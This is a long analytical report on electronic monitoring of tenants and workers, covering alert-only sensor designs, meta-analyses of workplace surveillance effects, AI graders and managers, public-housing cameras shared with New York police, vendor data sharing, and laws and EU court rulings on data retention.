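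A monitoring device can reveal private information even when it sends no alerts. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the extent of a data search should depend mainly on the filter's settings and on what its output reveals, "expressly or implicitly", to a human observer. Suppose a device alerts a landlord whenever a tenant has an overnight guest. After a month without alerts, he knows that she had none. He has learned something intimate about her, even though she broke no rule and the device worked perfectly. A month without alerts from a smoke sensor would tell him only that she didn't smoke at home.

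Rules can also change after the device is in place. Concord's staff moved the noise limit repeatedly without telling tenants. If an AI processes all sound, a landlord could make it report pets as well as parties by adding a line of instructions, without anyone visiting the flat. Scalia's point about permission helps the tenant, because accepting a device for one purpose doesn't mean accepting it for another. But she can hold the landlord to the original purpose only if she finds out about the change.

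The same goes for abilities the device already has. Tenants in Concord couldn't tell from the white box on the ceiling that it contained a motion sensor, and a promise not to use the sensor protects them less than a device without one would.

A tenant who doesn't know what triggers an alert has to guess. She might stop playing music after nine, or ask her brother not to stay, although both are allowed. The landlord receives no alert and concludes that the system hasn't harmed the tenant. Publishing the exact alert rules would prevent some of this, though she may still feel watched.

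Bambauer's worry about power applies to leases as well as to criminal law. She argues that American criminal codes are so broad that nearly everybody breaks some law, and that people have been safe largely because the police detect so little. Near-perfect detection would let officials choose whom to forgive. A tenant might break some small rule once a month, perhaps by leaving a pushchair in the hall. A caretaker who notices one breach in 50 would write her up about once every four years. Software that caught every breach would write her up 12 times a year, and the landlord could then evict the tenants he liked least.

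There is some evidence that landlords use cameras this way. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) found that camera systems play a growing part in evicting public housing tenants for minor lease infractions. Reliant Safety, which says it watches over 20,000 apartments, listed pet urination among the lease violations its system had detected, according to Slashdot's *Meet the Spy Tech Companies Helping Landlords Evict People*, a summary of a Vice report. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) predicts AI systems that will enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, with immediate fines.

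One argument for full enforcement is that a caretaker who notices one breach in 50 may mostly catch tenants he dislikes. Bambauer would keep the detection but require even-handed use and reserve arrest and prison for conduct bad enough to deserve them. A landlord could adopt a modest version by setting the same limits in every flat and reserving eviction for real danger or serious nuisance.

People who keep the rules may eventually lose the choice of going unwatched. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) predicts that personal AI assistants will vouch for their users to employers and landlords. People with the best records would volunteer their assistant's judgement first, the next best would follow so as not to look worse, and in the end anyone who shared nothing would look suspicious. Economists call this unravelling. More than 21 million American drivers already share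 driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40 per cent. Sharing a judgement based on one's whole private life is a much bigger step, so the prediction may prove wrong.

### Designs that make the promise checkable

The simplest safeguard is to process recordings on the device, so raw sound or video never leaves it. Landlords already use monitors from Concord that turn sound into a decibel figure and send only the figure. This protects what people say but not their routines, because a figure sent every minute is enough to estimate when somebody gets up. The owner can also change what the device looks for. Apple planned to check photographs against a library of known child abuse images as users uploaded them to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan after criticism. One objection to such scanning is that whoever controls the software could make it look for anything.

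An alert-only design goes further and sends nothing until the software detects a breach. Bambauer describes ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that picks up sound constantly but alerts police and saves the sound long term only when it matches gunfire. Concord's smoke alerts worked partly this way for the landlord, but Minut still received the air readings, so the data went to the company instead of being deleted.

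If a system sends only alerts, nobody can check whether an alert was false, because the evidence that could clear the tenant is gone. As with failed calls, the system could keep the data from the few minutes around each alert until the time to appeal runs out, but in this case on the device itself, where the tenant could open it.

Outside auditors could test whether a device does what its owner promises by reading the software, looking for stored recordings and measuring what the device transmits. Measuring transmissions is easier if the designer restricts the output. A monitor that may send only one signal an hour, on a fixed schedule, meaning either "all well" or "breach", can reveal at most 24 yes-or-no answers a day, whatever software it runs. Each Concord monitor sent about 1,440 sound readings a day. An auditor could confirm the limit from network traffic alone. However, audits don't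 cover the weeks between visits, and a software update can invalidate the last audit.

Outsiders, mostly uninvited, have tested products used in homes and workplaces, as with the San Francisco smart lock and the monitoring programs that shared workers' details with data brokers. They found problems that notices and privacy policies had not made clear, but by then people were already living and working with the devices.

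"Structured transparency" is a broader approach from researchers in AI governance and privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) describes technical tools for giving each party exactly the information it needs. One such tool is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data.

Suppose a landlord wants to know a building's total water use at night to find a leak, and one flat has used 140 litres. The flat's meter picks a random number, say 613, and sends it to the landlord's computer. It then subtracts 613 from 140 and sends the result, −473, to a computer belonging to the tenants' association. Every other flat does the same with its own random number. Each computer adds up the numbers it has received, and adding the two sums gives the building's total. Real systems choose the numbers so that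 the reading can't be inferred from either one alone, and neither side can work out what a single flat used unless the two pool their data.

Researchers in Estonia used the technique to compare education and tax records without merging them. The 2020 paper discusses what such tools could do but says they are "not complete solutions in and of themselves". A landlord would need a second party that tenants trust and that can run a computer, and many buildings have no tenants' association to fill that role. In a building with only one occupied flat, total water use would also reveal a lot about its tenant.

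*You Still See Me* (2024) points out that developers can use privacy techniques to hide people's data while building an AI system that can still watch those people closely. A vendor might truthfully advertise that it trained its software without seeing anyone's recordings, then sell it for counting a tenant's visitors. Cryptography also can't determine which questions a landlord may ask. If the landlord and the tenants' association jointly compute whether a guest slept in flat 12 last night, the method hides every reading from both of them but still gives the landlord the answer.

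## What monitoring achieves and what it does to the people watched

Employers who monitor staff usually expect more or better work, while landlords expect less smoking, crime and damage. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether monitoring improves work. On average, they have found almost no effect on performance and slightly more stress. Landlords' expectations need separate evidence, because a study of call-centre workers can't show whether a stairwell camera prevents burglaries. Whether monitoring works also matters legally, because some laws allow it only where it is necessary for a legitimate aim.

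### Performance, stress and job satisfaction

Two meta-analyses have pooled the workplace studies, combining many results into one estimate. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of a paper published in 2022, covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 here means that monitored and unmonitored people did not differ.

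| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Breaking workplace rules | 0.09 | – |

These correlations are small. If the two groups are equal in size and stress scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 per cent of the time. At 0.19, the figure is about 61 per cent.

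Ravid's early version found a small gain, 0.11, on the narrower measure of how well people did their assigned tasks. The published version, with more than 23,000 people, found no link between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

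An average near zero can also result from gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Ravid's team estimated that in about four out of five settings, the true correlation between monitoring and performance lies between −0.18 and 0.28. *The Invisible Eye*, a paper based on two field studies, links more frequent monitoring to better work and reports higher call quality when assessments were closer together. Managers who check often may also coach well, which would explain some of the link.

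It is hard to tell whether monitoring causes the extra stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in real workplaces and none in laboratories. They infer that laboratory studies underestimate the harm, which is plausible because a student who will be free in half an hour has little to worry about. But nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, while most of the workplace studies were not. Employers tend to monitor jobs such as call-centre work, which may be stressful anyway, so the workplace correlation could overstate the effect of monitoring.

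### Whether monitored workers break more rules

Employers often install monitoring to stop misconduct, but it can have the opposite effect. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show whether monitoring caused this behavior, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to buy cameras. So the researchers gave another 200 employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who were told they would be under electronic surveillance cheated more.

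Thiel and colleagues think people under surveillance feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who were treated fairly cheated less than those treated unfairly.

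The article gives no figure for the size of these effects. Siegel's figure of 0.09 for rule-breaking suggests that they are small on average, but it comes from only 11 samples, draws partly on an earlier paper by Thiel's group, and relies on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues.

Monitoring can deter a specific act when the worker knows that someone will respond. Thiel and colleagues mention theft by restaurant staff as an example. But when monitoring improves the behaviour it measures, other behaviour can get worse. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which truck drivers with electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. Drivers who could no longer make up a delay by working an extra hour may have driven faster instead.

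### When software does the judging

Most of this evidence is older than the tools employers now buy. Half of the studies in Siegel's analysis date from 2009 or earlier, and Ravid's team searched for studies in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. The studies in both analyses mostly concern simpler tools than a language model that grades every call. The newer experiments generally compare an AI evaluator with a human one, so they can't show whether either is better than no monitoring.

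Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 students to think up ideas for a theme park on a video call while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was an ordinary account that the researchers controlled. Three minutes in, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. When the students then worked alone, those monitored by the AI feed averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the others. In the AI group, 31 per cent criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of the others. In a repeat with 117 people, where both kinds of watcher sent the same written message, the averages were 6.2 ideas for the AI group and 7.7 for the others.

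For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 per cent. The researchers told about half the workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). Both human and AI graders rated the ChatGPT group's captions slightly lower than the other group's captions of equal length, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. The ChatGPT group was also about twice as likely to use outside tools, a rise of 9.7 percentage points.

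A manager who counted words would have recorded an improvement. Grading everything cost $11.67 with the AI and $6,480 with three graduate students. Many employers would accept slightly worse captions to save that much.

Workers don't always resist an AI manager, which may be the more worrying result. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people played three rounds of the video game Minecraft, trying to make an iron pickaxe in each. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI using rules based on the player's progress paid an average of 18 cents, yet its workers felt no less fairly treated and stayed about as motivated. A second AI, trained on other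 people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid an average of 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because people may accept a machine's verdict as long as it looks plausible, even when it costs them money. Schlund and Zitek's students were told they were doing badly however hard they worked. The first AI in the Minecraft study rated 88 per cent of attempts as intermediate, which is how 61 per cent of the players had rated themselves, while the second rated 47 per cent as beginner. The Minecraft players were mostly young men playing for cents over about 40 minutes, so the result might not hold for workers whose pay is reduced for a year. If it does, an employer can't treat a lack of complaints, such as the Co-op reported about its call scoring, as evidence that the scores are fair.

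Replacing supervisors with AI may also make a job less attractive when the purpose is safety. In *Let Me Check on You* (2026), Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate otherwise identical workplaces with human safety supervisors, AI monitoring, or both. They expected the AI systems to work about as well as people but rated those jobs as less satisfying and less meaningful. Adding human supervisors to the AI did not improve these ratings. The respondents were imagining the jobs, though, and workers who have seen an AI system prevent an accident might feel differently.

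Some workers may respond to monitoring by hiding what they know. In a survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, people who learned that surveillance data might train AI models said they would document their work less and try harder to evade monitoring. The experiment measured only intentions, but it suggests that employers who collect data to automate jobs may get worse data.

### What separates monitoring that helps

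The strongest case for monitoring is safety. GAO's 2025 report reviewed 122 studies, including 36 on physical health and safety. Thirteen of those 36 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, and four found that it increased the risk. People GAO interviewed attributed the difference to how employers use the data. A device that detects a spill helps remove a hazard, whereas a delivery schedule that ignores traffic encourages drivers to take risks.

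The number of studies doesn't show how many injuries monitoring prevents. One of the 13 studies found that wristbands could identify unsafe behaviour on building sites, but this helps only if someone acts on the information. The most striking figure comes from an Australian mining firm, which has an interest in the result. It reported that fatigue-related accidents fell almost to zero after it introduced headbands that track brainwaves.

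Stating a purpose for monitoring may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Ravid's early version, monitoring for safety or record-keeping correlated at 0.20 with task performance, compared with −0.05 for monitoring without a stated reason. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and Siegel's analysis found no clear difference by purpose. The best test is a randomised trial in an online labour market, *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025). It found that surveillance had no significant effect on average, but that output fell when employers introduced or removed it without telling workers that the decision was based on their performance. In what appears to be the same experiment, top performers' output dropped nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to switch the software off without being told why, but didn't fall when they were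 told this was a reward for good work.

Feedback is not a reliable remedy for the harms associated with monitoring. Among the studies in Siegel's analysis where the monitoring system gave feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, both much worse than without feedback. Performance was only slightly better with feedback. Performance targets were also associated with lower job satisfaction.

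The consequences attached to the feedback probably matter more. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine a call-centre job in which either an algorithm or a person reviewed some of their calls. Participants felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person when the aim was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve. Under the algorithm, the average intention to quit was 5.2 on a seven-point scale when the aim was evaluation and 4.3 when it was improvement.

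But an employer can call almost any monitoring developmental, as Multiverse does with the software that flags its instructors' pauses. Workers have more reason to believe the label if managers can't see individual results. In FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a scenario study of 886 people at a German university, monitoring felt more invasive and caused more anxiety about evaluation when managers had access to the data.

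Thiel and colleagues also advise employers to give staff a say in when surveillance is appropriate. Laboratory studies support this, but a survey of 365 blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations by Siegel, König and Jörg, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, did not. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and neither open-minded team leaders nor influential works councils (elected staff bodies) weakened the link. However, the survey measured general participation at work, not whether workers had helped to design the monitoring. Workers who had chosen what the system records, or vetoed part of it, could well react differently.

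### Cameras, sensors and evictions in housing

*Surveillance Technology in Public Housing* (Carr, 2024), a University of Michigan white paper, links the use of camera footage to rising evictions. It contains no new data and takes its main figures from a Washington Post investigation. Housing agencies used twice as much footage of minor lease breaches in 2022 as in 2021, and eviction rates in public housing doubled. But evictions would probably have risen without cameras, because a federal ban on many evictions for unpaid rent ended in August 2021. A better test would compare agencies that had just installed cameras with similar agencies that had not.

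The evidence from individual rule violations is firmer. Agencies have used footage against tenants for smoking in the wrong place and for removing a laundry basket from a communal room. These cases show that agencies enforce petty rules with cameras bought for security, sometimes with federal grants meant to tackle crime and drugs. They don't establish how many tenants have lost their homes this way.

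Carr also writes that cameras make no difference to crime, citing a 2011 evaluation by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. That study examined cameras in public places and found that crime fell in some areas but not in others. It is weak evidence about whether cameras reduce crime in a locked lobby. Some housing sites are also too small for a before-and-after count of crimes to show much. One site in Rolette, North Dakota, has 107 cameras for 100 residents, and burglaries there could halve by chance.

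Tenants often want more security. They complain about stolen parcels and damage to parked cars, but agencies have told them they can't access the footage to resolve such problems. Even a camera that works perfectly gives tenants little benefit if the landlord can use it in an eviction but they can't use it to find a stolen parcel.

The Concord housing authority's case for smoke and noise sensors rests on its own word and that of the company that sold them. The authority could have tested the sensors, because staff installed them one building at a time and for more than a year some tenants had them and others did not. It could have compared smoke complaints and the cost of cleaning vacated apartments in the two groups. To pay for themselves, the sensors would have to save more on cleaning than they cost in yearly service fees.

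A fall in alerts wouldn't prove that tenants were smoking less, because they might be smoking just as often beside an open window. Vendors' tallies of the lease violations their systems flagged, such as Reliant Safety's, also don't show whether the buildings became safer or cleaner.

### Visitors, carers and union organising

Some housing agencies use cameras to recognise people they have barred from the property. The cameras are meant to keep those people away, but the software can also keep away visitors it mistakes for them. Carr cites tests of software from the camera maker Verkada in which 15 per cent of matches in a crowd were wrong, rising to 85 per cent when faces were masked or at an angle. A visitor wearing a scarf over her face in winter could easily be misidentified.

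It is harder to measure whether monitoring discourages permitted guests from visiting, because a smart lock's log has no record of visits before the lock was installed. Researchers would have to ask tenants about visits before and after installation, in buildings with and without the devices. Home carers are a complicated case because, if they enter with their own code, the landlord gets a record of their working hours. A carer who arrives late might object to this, but the record might be welcome if a client accuses her of missing a visit.

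The experiments on workers are poorly suited to detecting effects on union organising, since most participants work briefly and don't know one another. In the Minecraft study they couldn't communicate at all, which Dong and colleagues list as a limitation. First-hand accounts, such as those in the California bossware study, are unlikely to reveal meetings that workers never called because the break room had a microphone. Comparing union votes at warehouses that introduced monitoring in different years would be a better test, provided employers didn't introduce the monitoring because a vote was coming.

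## How long recordings are kept and who else gets them

Studies of monitoring mostly measure what happens while the devices are running, but the recordings can cause trouble for years afterwards. A landlord may have no interest in how a tenant spends her evenings in March, but that may change in October, when she reports him to the housing inspector and he wants a reason to evict her. If he has kept the electronic lock's log, he can go through seven months of entries and count the nights her boyfriend stayed. He can check only the last seven days if the system deletes entries after a week.

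Software also improves while recordings are in storage. A call centre that recorded its calls in 2019 rarely had time to replay them. It could now run the whole archive through a language model and mark an agent down for a call she took seven years ago, using criteria written since then.

Deleting old records limits what a thief can steal and what a court can order a landlord to hand over. In a custody dispute, a father's lawyer might subpoena the lock's log to argue that the mother is often out at night. This could happen even if the landlord installed the lock for good reasons and never looked at the log.

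### What a retention period changes

If 300 homes each produce 1,440 sound readings a day, the total is 432,000 a day, or about 158 million a year. The table shows how many readings a landlord would hold under different rules. The last row assumes six alerts a day across all the homes.

| Rule | Readings held after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 157.7 million | 473 million |
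| Delete after 90 days | 38.9 million | 38.9 million |
| Delete after 30 days | 13 million | 13 million |
| Delete after 24 hours | 432,000 | 432,000 |
| Keep only the half-hour around each alert, for 30 days | 5,400 | 5,400 |

Storage costs won't push a landlord towards the lower rows. At 16 bytes a reading, a year of sound levels from 300 homes takes up about 2.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Somebody has to decide to delete the data and then set up software to do it. *A view from Brussels addressing data retention discrepancies*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that fewer than half of the organisations in a 2024 survey had even partly automated deletion.

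A 30-day limit on keeping readings protects a tenant's past better than her current routine. A month of readings from one home covers about 22 working days, which is enough to estimate when she gets up. But the landlord could no longer see that she used to get up two hours earlier, before she lost her job, or that a second person was moving about the home until last winter. To keep her routine private, he would have to delete readings within a day or so, or never receive them.

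### Why removing names often fails

Companies often reserve the right to keep "anonymised" data indefinitely, as Minut does with readings from its ceiling sensors. Removing tenants' names does not anonymise the data if their flat numbers remain, as they did in Concord's files. Replacing flat numbers with random codes is better, but someone with a few facts from other sources can still identify the tenants.

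Suppose an outsider gets a year of readings from 300 flats, labelled with codes instead of names, and knows from a tenant's social media that she slept elsewhere on four nights. If the average flat is empty one night in ten, and the four nights are unrelated, the chance that any other flat was empty on all four is one in 10,000. With 299 other flats, there is about a 3 per cent chance that anyone else fits. The outsider can then see her flat's readings for the rest of the year. Four nights around Christmas would be much less useful, since many of her neighbours would be away too.

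Work records can also identify people without naming them. A scanner log that lists "station 14, night shift" contains no name, but the rota shows who was there. An email address is even easier to link to a person, because some data brokers sell services that match it to a name, phone number and home address.

Combining many people's data protects their privacy better. Someone who sees only the average sound level across 300 homes each hour can learn almost nothing about any one home. This protection fails for small groups. If an employer publishes the average score of a two-person night shift, a worker who knows her own score can double the average and subtract her score to get her colleague's.

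### Vendors and the companies behind them

The company that runs the monitoring system is usually the first outsider to receive the data, and it may pass some of it on. Researchers from Northeastern, Vanderbilt and Berkeley tested nine programs that employers use to track working time and activity, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. According to Northeastern's announcement of the results, they signed up as an employer, set up accounts for workers, logged in as an employee and captured what the websites and apps sent to other companies. Their findings are therefore based on recorded data transfers, not on privacy policies or workers' suspicions.

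All nine programs sent identifying details, such as a name, email address or employer, to outside companies within a single session, according to *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026). The researchers counted 121 instances, with Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the recipients. Websites accounted for 104 instances and phone apps for 39, with some appearing in both. Most of the instances, 76 of 121, involved a manager's account.

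The programs also sent information about online activity, such as the user's internet address, device and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each program contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Recipients can use this information to tell when somebody is at work and roughly where, even without a name. Three of the nine programs could collect a worker's precise location at any time, even when the app was in the background.

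The study counts 145 domains that received the data. Northeastern University announced that the data went to "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, and the Associated Press repeated this. Some of the 145 domains belong to the same company, as google.com and googletagmanager.com do. Others provide a service the program may need, such as taking payments or answering customers' questions. The researchers saw the data leave but not what the recipients did with it, and they don't list screenshots or keystrokes among the data sent.

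The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse. Only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists left out some that the researchers found. An employer who read the privacy policy carefully could still unknowingly misinform her staff about who receives their data.

The researchers want lawmakers to ban selling workers' data, sharing it, or keeping it indefinitely. A ban on selling is easy to defend, because a firm doesn't need to sell its workers' details to run a time clock. A ban on all sharing would need exceptions, since many small employers rely on outside companies to run their payroll.

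### New York's public housing cameras and the police

Police usually have to ask a landlord for footage. Anthony Mascia, a police inspector, told the New York City Council in September 2025 that detectives investigating a crime in public housing had to collect footage from a housing authority office, during business hours, on a DVD or thumb drive. Tenants now suing the city say the authority also has an emergency unit that answers requests after hours. At 37 developments, however, the police had already had a direct connection for about a decade.

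The city then began connecting more cameras through Big Apple Connect, a programme that gives public housing residents free internet. Mascia testified that 68 cameras at one development were connected and that the police planned to connect 17,897 at 119 developments, as Groz reported in *NYPD Plans Massive Expansion of Real-Time Surveillance in NYCHA Housing* (2025). The footage feeds into the Domain Awareness System, a police database that also holds licence plate readings, emergency calls and arrest records, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD turns public housing Internet program into surveillance network*.

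On 6 August 2026 the tenant associations of two Brooklyn developments, the Langston Hughes and Samuel J. Tilden Houses, sued the city, its police department and the heads of the police and the housing authority. Brooklyn Defender Services' *Verified Petition* (2026) states that officers can go back through about 14 to 21 days of footage without telling the housing authority. If all 17,897 cameras recorded continuously, there would be six to nine million hours of stored video at any time. That is too much for any police force to watch, but software can search it, and the petition says the database supports face recognition.

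The tenants allege that officers can open live feeds on their phones without giving a reason, and that the department checks who has been watching only when somebody complains. They also argue that the police broke a city law requiring them to publish a policy at least 90 days before using new surveillance technology. They want the court to stop the programme and order the city to destroy the footage and prove it has done so.

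City Limits reported that the police and the housing authority declined to comment on the lawsuit, but both had defended the programme at the council hearing. Mascia said live access lets officers see a robbery in progress, find witnesses sooner and rule out suspects. He described a shooting, a homicide and an attempted murder in which the existing connections had helped identify the perpetrators. The housing authority's chief operating officer said that its cameras cover common areas, not doors, and that every resident leader she asks wants more of them. The police said of the city law that the programme had "only changed the method by which we access the cameras".

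When police had to request footage, each request took a detective some time and meant that someone outside the department knew about it, which limited what police did with the recordings. As the police say, the cameras were already there, and a robbery in progress is a good reason to want live video. But a direct feed also lets an officer follow a teenager's visitors for three weeks from his desk. Michal Gross, a public defender, told the council that police had labelled one of her clients a gang member because of friends and relatives they saw him with on live video.

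City officials couldn't tell the council how often the cameras had helped officers respond to crimes, or whether the connections had made anyone safer. The department could keep most of the speed and restore some of the old check by requiring officers to enter a reason before they open a feed and sending a copy of that reason to the housing authority. Mascia said the police could also share footage with federal immigration authorities "when required by law".

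### Public records and training data

The public learned about the New York plan through a records request. The city's technology office delayed a small internet provider's request for the contracts 16 times and released them only after a lawsuit, according to New York Focus' *Adams Quietly Uses Free Internet at NYCHA to Expand Police Surveillance* (2025). A records request in Concord also revealed how much the sensors had logged about tenants' movements.

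Public records laws could also expose the people recorded. A public landlord can reduce this risk by releasing contracts, device settings and totals to anyone who asks, but giving minute-by-minute readings only to the tenant they describe or someone acting for her. Private landlords generally don't have to answer records requests, so their tenants may learn about a system only through a lawsuit or a journalist.

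Vendors can use old recordings to train AI models. Thousands of calls that supervisors have already graded are ideal for training software that grades calls. Tenants could benefit too, because a smoke detector trained on air readings from lived-in flats would probably mistake frying for cigarette smoke less often.

A retention period doesn't fully protect people if the vendor trains AI models on their recordings, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. A call-centre agent's calls could also help build the software that replaces her, even if the recordings are later deleted. A landlord or employer who promises to delete recordings after 30 days should therefore forbid the vendor, in the contract, to train on them without the permission of the people recorded.

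### Three laws on deletion

Laws in Illinois and New York City set deadlines for deleting particular kinds of data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all information about identifiable people but sets no fixed deadline.

| Law | What it covers | When the holder must delete |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand or eye, held by private bodies | When the purpose is met or three years after the person's last contact, whichever comes first |
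| New York City Tenant Data Privacy Act | Data from keyless entry systems in residential buildings | Within 90 days for entry records |
| GDPR | Nearly all personal data | When the purpose no longer requires it |

The Illinois law also requires companies to publish a written policy stating how long they keep biometric data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, so companies have reason to comply. But the law would not help tenants in Concord, even if they lived in Illinois, because a decibel reading isn't biometric data and a public housing authority isn't a private body. Since the law covers only private bodies, it also doesn't apply to face recognition that a public landlord runs itself.

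Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Housing*, a guide from an American consumer group, describes New York City's protections for tenants with smart devices as the strongest. The law lets landlords keep identifiable entry records for only 90 days, which would limit how far back they could search for a boyfriend's visits. But they may keep anonymised records for longer, and four known nights away from home may be enough to identify a tenant in them. The law also leaves out cameras that watch an entrance without opening the door, so its deadline doesn't apply to the footage in the police lawsuit.

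The GDPR's storage limitation principle adapts better to different devices. A firm can justify keeping a worker's total hours for years, because she might claim unpaid overtime, but it would struggle to justify keeping a webcam photograph for more than a few days. However, whoever holds the data first decides how long their purpose requires keeping it, and most people never see that decision. Regulators sometimes disagree with it. France's privacy regulator fined Amazon partly for keeping detailed scanner data on every warehouse worker for 31 days.

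A fixed limit is easier to check but can be far too long. Michigan legislators have proposed a three-year cap on monitoring data. Under that cap, a system that takes one reading a minute in each of 300 homes could keep 473 million readings, about 36 times as many as under a 30-day limit.

### Europe's dispute over telephone records

European courts have dealt with a much larger version of the problem since the 2000s. A 2006 EU directive made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, in case the police needed them. The records included whom people contacted, when, for how long and where their phones were, but not what they said, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework on retention*. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive because it interfered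 disproportionately with privacy.

Several governments kept or passed similar laws, and the Court rejected those too. In 2022 it ruled against a German law that required companies to keep the data for only several weeks, according to The Local. *Data retention ruling*, by Breyer, a politician who campaigns against retention, quotes the Court's warning that such records can reveal "habits of everyday life" and people's social relationships. Governments may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only to protect national security. To fight serious crime, they have to target particular people, places or periods.

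In 2024 the Court became somewhat more flexible. In a case about illegal downloading in France, it allowed companies to keep everyone's internet addresses to investigate even ordinary offences, provided that a "watertight" separation from other data stopped anyone from building a picture of a person's private life. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed extending this idea to all traffic and location data. He still thought that a Belgian law fell short, partly because it didn't require real separation and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

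The European Commission has been considering a new EU law on data retention and had suggested that it might propose one by the end of June 2026. The prospects now look less certain because at least one influential government has reservations, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

Much of the Court's reasoning fits a landlord's sensor or an employer's log. The Court treats keeping records as an intrusion even if nobody opens them. That answers the Concord authority's defence that it never looked at the motion data. The Court also recognises that times and places can reveal a great deal even when no conversation is recorded. The German ruling undermines the claim that a few weeks of data are harmless.

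Szpunar's criticism of the Belgian law also applies to Concord, where the housing authority had no retention policy and in effect let the sensor company decide how long to keep data. His suggestion about separation is useful too, since a landlord could keep thermostat, lift and lock records in systems that nobody can search together. But separation would not hide much for some devices, such as locks, because every entry in a lock's log already has a name and a time.

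The telephone rulings apply only partly to landlords. They concern governments that compel companies to keep data on whole populations for the police, while a private landlord keeps records by choice and for its own purposes. In Europe, the GDPR limits landlords more directly than these rulings do. The Court's ranking of aims also has no real equivalent in a block of flats. Loud music at midnight ranks far below serious crime, which suggests stricter limits for a landlord. On the other hand, a landlord's sensors cover a few hundred homes rather than a country, and landlords have repairs to make and neighbours' complaints to settle. None of these rulings binds an American court.

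### What is worth keeping

Graham Dwyer, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Ireland, challenged the use of phone records at his trial, and his case led to one of the EU Court of Justice's 2022 rulings. Under that court's rules, the records might not have been kept. The Irish Supreme Court upheld his conviction, but future investigations may have fewer such records to use.

It is hard to say how often police cases depend on retained data. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that police officers interviewed for a 2020 study for the European Commission couldn't provide reliable figures. It also describes a 2026 study of 11 countries that found lower crime at least a year after retention laws began. The effect seemed to come from people's sense of being watched, not from extra arrests. That feeling may be useful for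 reducing crime on the street, but it is part of the harm of surveillance at home.

Campaigners against blanket retention prefer a "quick freeze", in which companies delete data on their ordinary schedule unless the authorities tell them to preserve particular data. Keeping the readings around each alert until the appeal deadline works similarly, and in a building a neighbour's complaint could also trigger the freeze. European police agencies object that companies often delete the data before a request arrives, and a landlord would have the same problem if a neighbour waited a month to complain. The ordinary retention period should therefore be about as long as people usually take to complain.

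An accused person may need more than a half-hour of recordings. A call-center agent who suspects that scoring software gives her lower scores because of her accent would need months of calls from colleagues who speak differently to compare with her own. Under a 30-day limit, her employer would delete those calls before she noticed the pattern. The employer could instead keep everyone's scores and a small random sample of calls for a year, accessible only to whoever investigates the complaint.

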